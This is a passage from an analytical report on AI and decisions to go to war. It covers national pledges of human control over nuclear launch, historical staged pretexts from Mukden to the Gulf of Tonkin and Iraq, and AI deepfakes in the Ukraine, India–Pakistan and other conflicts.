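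According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly by June 2025 that they intended to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* reported that India told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that people should decide on nuclear use. Russia has made no similar pledge. It is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, so a person might order the launch but have little control over the drone afterwards.

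American law requires less than the presidents promised. The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement sets no technical standard or penalty. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have banned spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but the same Congress did not pass it.

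On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour. The resolution doesn't bind states, but it put the subject on the agenda for the following year's session.

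Washington, London and Paris promised human control but voted against the resolution calling for it. They may have done so partly because the resolution covers whole systems, from satellites to silos, rather than a single decision. Chris McGuire, a former American official who took part in the 2022 review, told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout" nuclear command and will greatly improve early warning, as long as the president alone decides to launch. The resolution would not ban AI from these systems, but governments that want to use AI widely may not want other states to define "oversight" for them.

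### Petrov's job

Petrov was deciding what to tell the people who would decide whether to launch. A government could replace every officer in his position with a program and still keep the promise of November 2024, because a national leader would make the final decision.

The American pledge of 2022 is broader because it covers "informing" the president. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that governments have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop". The term might cover an officer who had 20 seconds to approve a computer's assessment as well as one who telephoned the radar station to check it. Other countries couldn't tell which kind of review a government used because, as Vaddi says, armed forces keep their use of AI secret.

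A president who makes the decision herself could still be misled by a single number. If her advisers call the system in the earlier example "99 per cent reliable", she may reasonably think that missiles are almost certainly coming, although the chance is about 1 per cent. Somebody would have to notice the confusion and explain it to her within six minutes. The list of options could also mislead her if software ranked the possible strikes and left out the option of waiting for the radars.

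McGuire's argument for using AI in early warning is still good, because fewer false alarms would mean fewer occasions for such mistakes. A ban on AI in warning systems could leave officers with worse information. But the promises made so far mostly concern the last few minutes, when a leader decides whether to launch, and the errors of 1979 and 1983 began earlier than that.

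## How past pretexts for war were made, and what they achieved

The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983 did not lead to war, but false reports of much smaller attacks have preceded several wars. Some of the people behind these reports fabricated an event or a document. Others passed on only the genuine evidence that supported a claim. Many convinced themselves of a false claim and then repeated it in good faith. AI mainly makes fabrication easier, so it matters how much fabrication contributed to past wars.

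### Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila

On the night of 18 September 1931 a small explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. The Japanese army, whose own soldiers had set the charge, blamed Chinese saboteurs and held the city by morning. Crouch Rare Books' *The Lytton Report*, a bookseller's description of the international inquiry that followed, attributes the explosion to a member of Japan's 29th Regiment. A summary by the Library of Congress repeats the army's false account, attributing the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

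The plotters had to deceive their own government as well as foreigners. Two staff officers, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, had planned the operation without the cabinet's approval. While the army spread across Manchuria, Japan's diplomats told the League of Nations that the troops were going back to the railway zone. On 30 September, the League's Council passed a resolution noting Japan's statement that it had no territorial designs on Manchuria. By the time a League commission under Lord Lytton reached Manchuria in April 1932, the army had set up a puppet state there, Manchukuo.

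Lytton's commission reported that autumn that Japan's operations were not legitimate self-defence, noting that the damage to the track had not stopped the next southbound train from arriving on time. But it allowed that officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. This gave the plotters too much credit, though proof of the plot came only after 1945. The League refused to recognise Manchukuo, and Japan left the League and kept its army in Manchuria.

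On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a farmer known for his Polish sympathies, whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before, drugged and shot. The attack was one of about two dozen staged incidents. Germany invaded Poland the next morning, and Hitler cited the border incidents in a speech without mentioning Gleiwitz. German officials took American correspondents to the scene but allowed no neutral investigation, and few foreigners believed the German account.

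Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for war and that its credibility didn't matter. Much of what historians know about the raid comes from a 1945 affidavit by its leader, Alfred Naujocks, so some details depend on one man's account, and he had reasons to slant it.

On 26 November 1939 seven shells landed near Mainila, a Soviet village on the Finnish border, and the Soviet government claimed that Finnish artillery had caused casualties. Finland's commander had already pulled his guns out of range to prevent such an accusation, and the war diaries of the nearby batteries confirm this. Finland proposed a neutral inquiry. The Soviet government refused, renounced its non-aggression pact with Finland and attacked on 30 November. The Russian historian Pavel Aptekar later found no casualties in the daily reports of the Soviet units in the area. Soviet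 war games in 1938 and 1939 had used border incidents at Mainila as the start of a war.

Finland's rebuttal was about as good as a small country could prepare, but it didn't delay the Soviet invasion. It may have helped afterwards, since the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939. Hitler and Stalin could get by with crude fabrications because nobody whose consent they needed could check them.

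### The plan to blame Cuba

In March 1962 the head of the American government's secret campaign against Fidel Castro asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, for pretexts for invading Cuba. They replied about a week later with *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), better known as Operation Northwoods. They suggested that friendly Cubans in uniform could stage an attack on the American base at Guantánamo. They also suggested blowing up an American ship and blaming Cuba, or running a "Communist Cuban terror campaign" in Florida, in which some refugees might be wounded.

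The most elaborate proposal was to fake a Cuban attack on an airliner. Technicians would paint an air force plane to look exactly like a civilian aircraft belonging to a CIA company. Passengers with false identities would board the duplicate, and the original would be converted into a pilotless drone. The two planes would meet south of Florida, and the passenger plane would then drop to low altitude and land at a military airfield. The drone would fly on over Cuba, broadcast a distress call saying that Cuban fighters were attacking it, and explode on a radio signal. Radio stations would then tell the United States what had happened, so Washington would not have to "sell" the incident itself.

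In another plan, a fighter pilot flying last in a group would radio that Cuban jets had hit him, then slip away to a secure base while a submarine scattered aircraft parts in the sea. The other pilots would go home with "a true story as far as they knew". Deceiving them would work better than asking them to lie, because they would have nothing to confess.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to influence world opinion and the United Nations, and expected casualty lists in American newspapers to produce a "helpful wave of national indignation". They listed people who must not see the paper, including the regional commanders and American officers assigned to NATO. They wanted to act within months, before Cuba signed a defence treaty with the Soviet Union or hosted Soviet bases.

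President Kennedy did not want the war, and no invasion followed. According to *Operation Northwoods* (2007), an introduction to a copy of the memorandum posted online, he refused to carry out the plan. In an account reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Operation Northwoods*, the chiefs kept pressing for early intervention until Kennedy moved their chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, to NATO. Both accounts are secondary, and they don't establish how closely Kennedy considered the individual proposals. The chiefs called their list preliminary. Still, the memorandum, which stayed secret until the late 1990s, is unusually direct evidence that senior officers in a democracy would propose fabricating an attack.

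### Two nights in the Gulf of Tonkin

In 1964 the United States was helping South Vietnam fight an insurgency supported by the communist North. American destroyers patrolled the North's coast to collect intelligence, including radio and radar signals. Separately, under a Pentagon plan, South Vietnamese commandos in fast boats raided islands and radar stations along the same coast. American officials didn't expect the North to connect the patrols with the raids.

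On the afternoon of 2 August, less than three days after a raid on the island of Hon Me, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer Maddox. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had warned American commanders that an attack was possible. The Maddox fired first, with three warning rounds, although President Johnson's administration later insisted that the North Vietnamese had. One bullet hit the Maddox. Intercepts showed that the boats had received conflicting orders, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. Johnson sent a protest and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, but did not retaliate.

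Two nights later both ships reported another attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, the NSA historian Robert Hanyok reconstructed that night from 122 intelligence reports and many other records, most of which no earlier account had used. He concluded that there was no attack.

The first alert rested on a mistranslation, or at least an overconfident reading. At 6.15 in the evening, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent a highest-priority warning that North Vietnamese boats might be about to attack the destroyers. The Marines had intercepted only the first part of a message, an order for some boats to prepare for "military operations" that named no target. The Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long movement, such as a voyage. Navy analysts at San Miguel, in the Philippines, read the same message as an instruction about refuelling a damaged boat.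 They saw nothing urgent in it and gave their report a lower priority, so it went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. The wrong reading arrived first because it seemed more urgent, and software that sorts reports by urgency could easily deliver them in the same order.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, believed the alert reported actual North Vietnamese plans and headed out to sea. His radar operators soon saw contacts appear, vanish and reappear elsewhere. At about 9.40 the destroyers opened fire. At almost the same moment, Phu Bai reported that the two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August, including one named in its first alert, were waiting for a tow.

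The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the crews thought they had dodged over two dozen torpedoes. Their sonar was picking up the noise of their own propellers, which reflected off the rudders whenever the ships turned sharply, so each turn to avoid a torpedo produced the sound of another one. Navy pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Within an hour of the end of the firing, Herrick reported that the "entire action leaves many doubts", except for an apparent ambush at the beginning, and he later suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

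Frightened sailors on a dark, rough sea had looked for an attack because they had been told to expect one, but nobody had lied up to this point.

### The translation that settled the doubts

By 2 p.m. in Washington, Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnam, but doubts about the reported attack were arriving from the Pacific. At 2.33 the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. It claimed two aircraft shot down and included the sentence "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". Just before 5 p.m., McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened, two of which came from this translation. The strike order reached the Pacific commander at about 7 p.m.

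For four and a half hours, the translation gave Johnson and McNamara a reason not to reverse the decision to retaliate, though it had not prompted that decision. In 1968 McNamara told the Senate that the intercepts had justified the decision but were not the deciding factor.

Hanyok found that NSA analysts had probably combined two separate messages. The first matched North Vietnamese claims about the fighting on 2 August. The second described aircraft falling into the sea, which were most likely flares that observers near the coast had seen that night. San Miguel had translated the key phrase as "two comrades", which fits the casualties of 2 August, but NSA headquarters changed "comrades" to "ships".

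The timing also meant that the first message could hardly have been a report on the outcome of the fighting. A North Vietnamese operator had logged it at 10.42 p.m. local time, about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Before then, someone had to write it, encrypt it by hand and probably relay it through another station, so it was written close to the first shots or earlier. The translation did not show when the operator had logged the message, so readers in Washington relied on the time the NSA issued the translation, which was after the fighting.

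The analysts were working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. One recalled that they were unsure which fight the message described. They decided it was the reported battle largely because the message had arrived during it, a decision Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss".

### How the NSA defended the mistake

The early errors were easy to make under pressure, but the later handling of the intercepts is harder to excuse because the agency's summaries became more certain even as evidence against an attack accumulated.

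In its first summary, the NSA admitted that the boats in the original alert seemed not to have taken part, and suggested that others might have come from a base called Quang Khe. According to Hanyok, those boats would have had to travel 58 per cent faster than their top speed, and they carried no torpedoes. In its third summary, on 6 August, the NSA claimed that the intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that the North Vietnamese had carried out preplanned attacks. One supporting quotation, "Khoai had met the enemy", came from an order that San Miguel had translated as "when you meet the enemy", an instruction for some future clash. Such summaries normally had to cite their source reports, but these did not, so readers could not easily have discovered the discrepancy.

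McNamara found the third summary insufficient. The NSA asked the listening team on the Maddox for any intercept that would prove an attack, and within five hours the team replied that it had none. On the same day, 6 August, American listeners picked up a North Vietnamese account of the recent fighting. It covered 2 August and the American air strikes of 5 August but included nothing about 4 August, and no later evaluation used it.

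In October an NSA officer, Delmar Lang, compiled a chronology of the affair. He included six of the 59 intelligence reports relevant to 4 August, and all six could suggest North Vietnamese aggression. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the agency based its answers on this chronology, so the committees did not receive the other 53 reports.

The lack of radio traffic about an attack on the night of 4 August is probably the best evidence that there wasn't one. On 2 August, American listeners had heard the North Vietnamese track the Maddox, pass orders and argue over whether to attack. Two nights later, with the same equipment, they heard nothing of the kind. If they would have picked up some trace of a real attack nine times in ten, hearing nothing cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were. This isn't proof, but it outweighs the ships' radar evidence of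 an attack.

### Did anyone lie about Tonkin?

Hanyok thinks that people at the NSA deliberately skewed the evidence by choosing what supported the claim of an attack and leaving out what didn't. He found no conspiracy, no invented intercepts and no memorandum explaining their motives, and he accepts the staff's denial that they bent to political pressure. He thinks they believed the attack had happened and explained away the contrary evidence, and that this self-deception led them to select the evidence as they did.

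The NSA published a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), alongside later releases. In it Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, agreed that no attack had occurred but denied that anyone had deliberately skewed the intelligence. He pointed out that the agency had sent its individual reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others at the time, and that Lang's chronology was for internal use. He added that Johnson knew about the uncertainty over "comrades", since he mentioned it in his memoirs. Giles also argued that the NSA was in no position to contradict eyewitnesses, and that it routinely destroyed old intercepts, which could explain why the Vietnamese text of the crucial message is missing.

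Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the eyewitnesses had contradicted each other and that the agency's misleading reports had supported the weaker testimony. He added that the missing items were numbered reports and their attachments, apparently the only ones missing from the series, and not raw intercepts of the kind the agency threw away. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had also written in December 1967 that the original intercepts were still in storage.

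Giles is right that officials could have seen much of the contrary evidence, and the discussion of "comrades" counts against a simple cover-up. But sending a busy office dozens of separate reports is different from telling it that they undermine the agency's conclusion. Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, recalled that everyone wanted the intercepts quickly, without giving analysts time to study them. He also said his colleagues knew the Navy's information was bad but had orders to give the facts without commenting on the evidence.

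Others judge the participants more harshly. A press report reproduced in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* quoted unnamed people who said NSA officers had distorted the intelligence to cover up their mistakes. That is plausible, but Hanyok's study says the motive will probably never be known. Paters, a retired naval officer, concludes that high officials deceived the public, which is more convincing about the background than about the attack itself. McNamara assured the Senate that the patrols had no connection with South Vietnamese raids, and in 1968 he did not mention that another raid had been under way on the night of 4 August. He may have sincerely believed that North Vietnam had attacked, but the claim that the attack was unprovoked is much harder to defend as an honest mistake.

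Johnson also had a use for an attack. In June his officials had drafted a resolution allowing him to use force in South-East Asia, but he shelved it because he feared it would spoil his moderate image before the November election. After 4 August the Senate passed a version of it with only two votes against. Six weeks later two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same gulf, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. A search found no debris, and Johnson did nothing. Perhaps officials had become more careful, but Johnson also already had his resolution.

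Hanyok finished his study in 2001, but the NSA did not release it until November 2005. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, says senior officials had tried to block its release. The New York Times reported that they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

### Iraq and Curveball

The American and British case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on the claim that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme, rather than on a single incident. An important source for the claim about biological weapons was an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports but would not let American intelligence officers question him.

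On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council on the word of an eyewitness, Curveball, and said that solid sources supported what he was telling the Council. Before the speech, an American official who had met Curveball once read a draft and objected. A CIA colleague replied by email that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said. The Senate Intelligence Committee published this exchange in its report of July 2004.

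The same report concluded that the intelligence agencies had overstated most of their main judgements about Iraq's weapons or lacked the evidence for them. Before the war, the State Department's intelligence bureau had doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts had doubted that certain aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. The agencies recorded these objections in their secret assessment of October 2002 but left much of the doubt out of the public version. Anyone with a security clearance could have noticed that the public version was selective.

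A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change those judgements, but its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence. Some Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee thought there had been pressure. In Britain, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence didn't justify, and had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options. The inquiry did not find that Blair had invented evidence.

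Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story, saying he wanted to bring down Saddam. The Iraq case also involved forged documents about a sale of uranium from Niger. International inspectors obtained copies in February 2003, and their chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The invasion began 13 days later. This suggests that detecting fakes quickly may not prevent wars, although the forged documents were only one part of a much larger case.

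### The six cases compared

| | Mukden, 1931 | Gleiwitz, 1939 | Mainila, 1939 | Northwoods, 1962 | Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the claim? | Chinese saboteurs bombed a Japanese railway | Poles seized a German radio station | Finnish guns shelled Soviet troops | Cuba would get the blame for attacks on Americans and others | North Vietnamese boats attacked two destroyers | Iraq had banned weapons and was developing more |
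| What happened? | Japanese soldiers set the charge | SS men staged the raid | Soviet guns fired the shells | Nobody carried out the plan | There was no attack | Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion |
| Who produced the evidence? | Japanese officers in Manchuria | SS and Gestapo | Soviet security police and army | American armed forces, had the plan gone ahead | Ships' crews, listening posts, NSA | Curveball and other sources, American and British agencies |
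| Whom did it have to persuade? | Tokyo, the Japanese public, the League | Germans and foreign governments | Soviet citizens and foreign governments | American public, United Nations | Johnson, Congress, the public | Congress, Parliament, Security Council |
| Who doubted it at the time? | China, then Lytton's commission | Most foreign observers | Finland, foreign journalists | Kennedy refused the plan; his reasons are unclear | Herrick, pilots, some CIA and NSA staff | Some American analysts and German officials, UN inspectors |
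| Had leaders already decided? | The plotters had; the cabinet had not | Yes | Almost certainly | No | On air strikes, within hours; on a larger war, no | Washington largely had; Britain still needed Parliament |
| How long did exposure take? | About a year for an official rejection, 14 or more for proof | Six years | Doubts at once, archival proof after about 50 years | About 35 years | Under four years for serious public doubts, 41 for the NSA study | One to two years |

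### When the pretext made a difference

The pretexts at Gleiwitz and Mainila made the least difference. Hitler had decided on war before Naujocks reached the radio station, and the Soviet army was ready to attack Finland within four days of the shelling. Both governments wanted a justification to give their own people, and the Soviet government also wanted a way out of a treaty. More convincing fabrications might have embarrassed Poland and Finland for longer, but Germany and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have attacked anyway.

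Curveball's story probably made little difference to Washington's decision either. Congress had authorised the war in October 2002, nearly four months before Powell spoke, and the CIA email suggests that by February some officials expected war whatever Curveball had said. The wider claim that Iraq had banned weapons mattered more, especially in Britain. Blair's legal case depended on disarming Iraq, and the House of Commons voted on that basis two days before the invasion. Without the claim, the United States might well have invaded anyway, but probably without British troops.

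At Mukden the staged explosion had a larger effect, because the plotters did not control the government. It gave them an excuse to start fighting before the cabinet could forbid it, and made it awkward for ministers to disown the army afterwards. The plotters might have found another excuse a few months later, so it is safer to say that the explosion determined when the conquest began than that it caused the conquest.

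Tonkin is the hardest case to judge. Some historians think the false attack hardly mattered, since Johnson's officials had drafted their resolution in June and wanted a larger American role. Real attacks followed on the Bien Hoa air base in November and at Pleiku in February 1965, after which the sustained bombing of the North began. On this view, the false attack affected when Congress gave Johnson his authority but probably didn't change the war itself.

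But Johnson was not seizing every excuse, since he had not retaliated for the real attack of 2 August. The strikes of 5 August, at least, depended on the false report of a second attack. The Phu Bai report about the tow and the San Miguel report about refuelling were both sent before seven o'clock that evening in Washington. If McNamara had seen them, with the word "comrades" restored, he would have had good reason to ask Johnson to wait for Herrick's search of the water in the morning.

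## Could AI-made evidence tip a decision to intervene?

A fake made with AI would matter most if, like the mistranslated intercept of August 1964, it reached leaders before they had committed themselves and before anyone had checked it. Most of the best-known fakes of recent wars failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes TREAD, a research system that a team at Northwestern University built from free software. An actor records 15 to 20 minutes of video, and the program combines it with a photograph and a voice recording of the target. After several hours of training, the program can reproduce whatever the actor says on camera with the target's face and voice. The computers cost perhaps $10,000. By late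 2024, according to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, half an hour of speech in a cloned voice cost less than $10.

CSIS also tested nearly 1,300 North Americans on real and AI-made images, recordings and videos. Participants told real from fake 51.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and did worse when the audio was in a foreign language. AI tools have improved since then. But an intelligence service can ask where a clip came from, look for the original footage and telephone the person in it.

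### The video Russia was said to be planning

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American government announced that Russian intelligence was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack. In the U.S. State Department's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022), the spokesman Ned Price described a film with false explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners, and called it one of several options Russia was considering. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *U.S. warns Russia may use fake video as pretext* reports that, according to American officials, the Kremlin meant to use the film to accuse Ukraine of genocide against Russian speakers.

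Price did not mention AI. The plan he described needed a film crew and actors, much as the American plans against Cuba had in 1962. Some later accounts still call it a planned deepfake, including the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, published by the Lieber Institute.

When reporters asked for evidence, Price said he had declassified the intelligence. One asked where it was, and he replied, "I just delivered it." The reporter brought up Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Price also said that if the film never appeared, this would not prove that Russia had never planned it. He was right, but this left the public with no way to check the claim.

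Nasu says the false flag plan did not play a major role. Cruder staging did take place. On 18 February, the Russian-backed leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk published video appeals for an urgent evacuation. The files' metadata showed that the leaders had recorded the appeals two days earlier, but this exposure didn't delay the invasion.

### A fake surrender and a fake boast

On 16 March 2022, hackers put a video on the website of the television station Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. They also put the message on the station's live news ticker. Byman and colleagues attribute the video to Russia, but Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reported that it was not clear who had made it. Viewers noticed that the accent was wrong and the head didn't look right. Zelensky posted a denial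 minutes after the station reported the hack, according to a Wired article quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

Ukraine was well prepared. The same article, Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022), reports that a government centre had warned of such a fake on 2 March. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast". A leader in a bunker without a connection could not have replied fast. For the fake to work, soldiers would also have had to accept an order to surrender from a website, although armies normally send orders through their own channels.

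The second fake was better timed. On 22 March 2024, gunmen killed at least 139 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Within hours NTV, a Russian television channel, broadcast a clip in which Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, seemed to say that it was "fun in Moscow today" and promise more such fun. The BBC's *Moscow attack* showed that the clip combined two interviews from the previous week, probably with an AI-generated voice. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation exposed the clip the next day. NewsGuard's *A video shows Ukrainian official Oleksiy Danilov stating Ukraine played a role* (2024) found that a presenter on Russian state television had posted the claim to an audience of more than 156,000. She later added a note that the clip might be a deepfake, but left the post up.

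Sources disagree about who made the video. NewsGuard calls its origin unclear, while Salkanović (2024) says NTV produced it. Coynash (2024), in *Russian propaganda TV broadcast deepfake video to blame Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence suggested somebody had prepared it in advance. That would imply foreknowledge of the attack, but a competent editor with voice-cloning software could have made the video that evening, since the two interviews it used dated from 16 and 19 March and were on YouTube.

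President Putin and the head of his security service, the FSB, later blamed Ukraine. According to EDMO's *How disinformation is supporting Kremlin's narrative that blames Ukraine*, neither offered proof. Even Belarus's president, a close ally, contradicted part of their account by saying the gunmen had first fled towards his country. The clip may have helped persuade Russian viewers, but their government had already been at war with Ukraine for two years.

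### Four days between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The killings were real, but the two governments disagreed about who was behind them. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

On 8 May several Indian news outlets reported, based on a video, that Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, had admitted losing two fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference he had given the previous December. Somebody had added a new soundtrack, most likely AI-generated. The Times of India rewrote its report, and three other outlets took theirs down. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) debunked the video on 9 May, with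 confirmation from Hany Farid, a forensic expert.

Professional journalists believed this fake or didn't check it, during a fight between two nuclear powers. But it was poorly suited to widening the war, because the fake general expressed regret, said Pakistan did not believe in war and urged dialogue. If it affected Indian opinion at all, it might have made Indians more satisfied with what their air force had already done, or more confident about doing it again.

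Pakistan's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, repeated and perhaps believed a cruder fake. On 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, he told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the undisputed king of the skies. Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the newspaper had published no such article and that the page appeared to be AI-generated. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* noted errors including a misspelling of the newspaper's web address. According to Alt News' *Pak deputy PM leads nation in praising Air Force*, the Indian government accused Pakistan of deliberately giving the fake official weight. Dar may simply have failed to check a flattering headline, but a minister might make the same mistake before a war.

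Much of the false material did not require AI. On the first day of fighting, the Indian channel Aaj Tak showed footage of missiles supposedly hitting the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) traced the footage to a 2023 report on Israeli air strikes in Gaza. Old footage is easy to find, and it looks real because it shows real events. According to Iyer's *Assessing AI and the Future of Armed Conflict* (2024), a 2024 report by the human rights organisation WITNESS found that genuine material in a false context was still the main way to deceive people on a large scale.

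Joyojeet Pal, who studies politics and social media at the University of Michigan, thought the misinformation "had the power to push two nuclear armed countries closer to war" (Hindi, 2025, in *Pal*). Testing this judgement about what might have happened would require knowing what the two cabinets watched, and whether public anger made them order strikes they would otherwise have refused.

AI-made combat videos also spread during the Iran war of 2026. Fake battle footage can affect morale or make it harder to win public support for a ceasefire, but it appears after the decision to start fighting.

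### Fakes that worked better

Byman and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which hackers spread false quotations from the emir of Qatar, including on the state news agency's website. Qatar promptly denied them, but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations less than two weeks later and imposed a blockade. These governments had quarrelled with Qatar for years over its foreign policy and its broadcaster, Al Jazeera, so the quotations were probably a pretext. A fake video of the emir might have fooled more people, but text was enough for governments that wanted a confrontation.

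Deceiving an official in private could be more dangerous than deceiving the public, because people online can't debunk a private call while it is happening. In 2022 the mayors of several European cities held video calls with someone they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. CSIS attributes the deception to live face-swapping software, though German journalists concluded that the impostors had re-edited footage from a real interview. Berlin's mayor became suspicious during her call, but Vienna's finished his without noticing.

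False evidence can also influence a decision when there is little time to check it. In May 2023 an AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief fall in American share prices, because traders could lose money by waiting for confirmation. A government that expects an attack within minutes has a similar reason not to wait. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, the analyst Erin Dumbacher has warned in Foreign Affairs that a few minutes of false information could do irreversible harm in a nuclear confrontation. The warning systems described earlier don't take their data from social media, but a president might well be readier to believe an ambiguous radar report if she had just seen a fake video of a rival leader announcing an attack.

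The fake most likely to tip a decision would therefore be more like the false intercept that might reach Ostra's analysts at three in the morning than like the Danilov clip. It would come from a source the analysts trusted and agree with what the sound program had reported. Such a fake might have only a dozen readers and stay secret in an intelligence file for years. Television viewers expose bad fakes within hours, so the public record probably overstates how often fakes fail.

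The law offers little protection against faked evidence. Nasu points out that a deepfake cannot create a right of self-defence, any more than the staged explosion at Mukden could. But making the deepfake may be legal. A 1936 treaty forbids broadcasting false information likely to harm international understanding, but few states belong to it. The customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only coercion, and lying to one's own public may not count. The rules on treachery that Akkuş (2025) discusses in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* apply only during a war.

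### Calling real footage fake

Fakes can also affect a decision by weakening real evidence, which produces the liar's dividend. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an authentic recording of the order would come to light if Vell's army had shelled the patrol, and a 1 per cent chance that somebody would produce a convincing forgery if it had not. Someone who thought Vell's guilt as likely as not should be about 98 per cent sure of it after hearing the recording. If forging becomes easy and the 1 per cent rises to 20, the same authentic recording should leave the listener only 67 per cent sure, even though nobody has forged anything.

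Venezuela tried to benefit from this doubt in September 2025. After American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people, President Trump called the dead drug traffickers and published footage of the strike. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that the video looked AI-made. His evidence was an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot that this was very likely, which is no substitute for a forensic test. Reuters ran initial checks with a manipulation-detection tool and found no sign of manipulation.

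The denial lasted no more than about ten days. By then Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, was accusing the United States of having openly confessed to killing 11 people. Venezuela gained more by condemning the killings than by denying them, and it couldn't easily do both. The denial also didn't stop further strikes, because the American government did not need Venezuela to accept the footage.

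The clip was also misleading because it left out a second strike on the boat. In December the White House confirmed that American forces had carried out that strike, and news reports said it had killed two survivors of the first. No detection tool could have revealed the omission, because the footage was genuine.

Denials probably work best on people who already want to believe them. CSIS notes that both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas have often dismissed real material as fake. The Conversation's *Deepfakes in warfare* describes a study of online discussion about Ukraine, in which people called real videos fake and some believed deepfakes had replaced world leaders who had died. This distrust may also restrain a government planning a deception. If Ostra's undecided members of parliament no longer trust recordings, a forged one is less likely to win their votes, but they may also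 decline to help a neighbour under attack because they doubt real evidence.

### Advice that agrees with the minister

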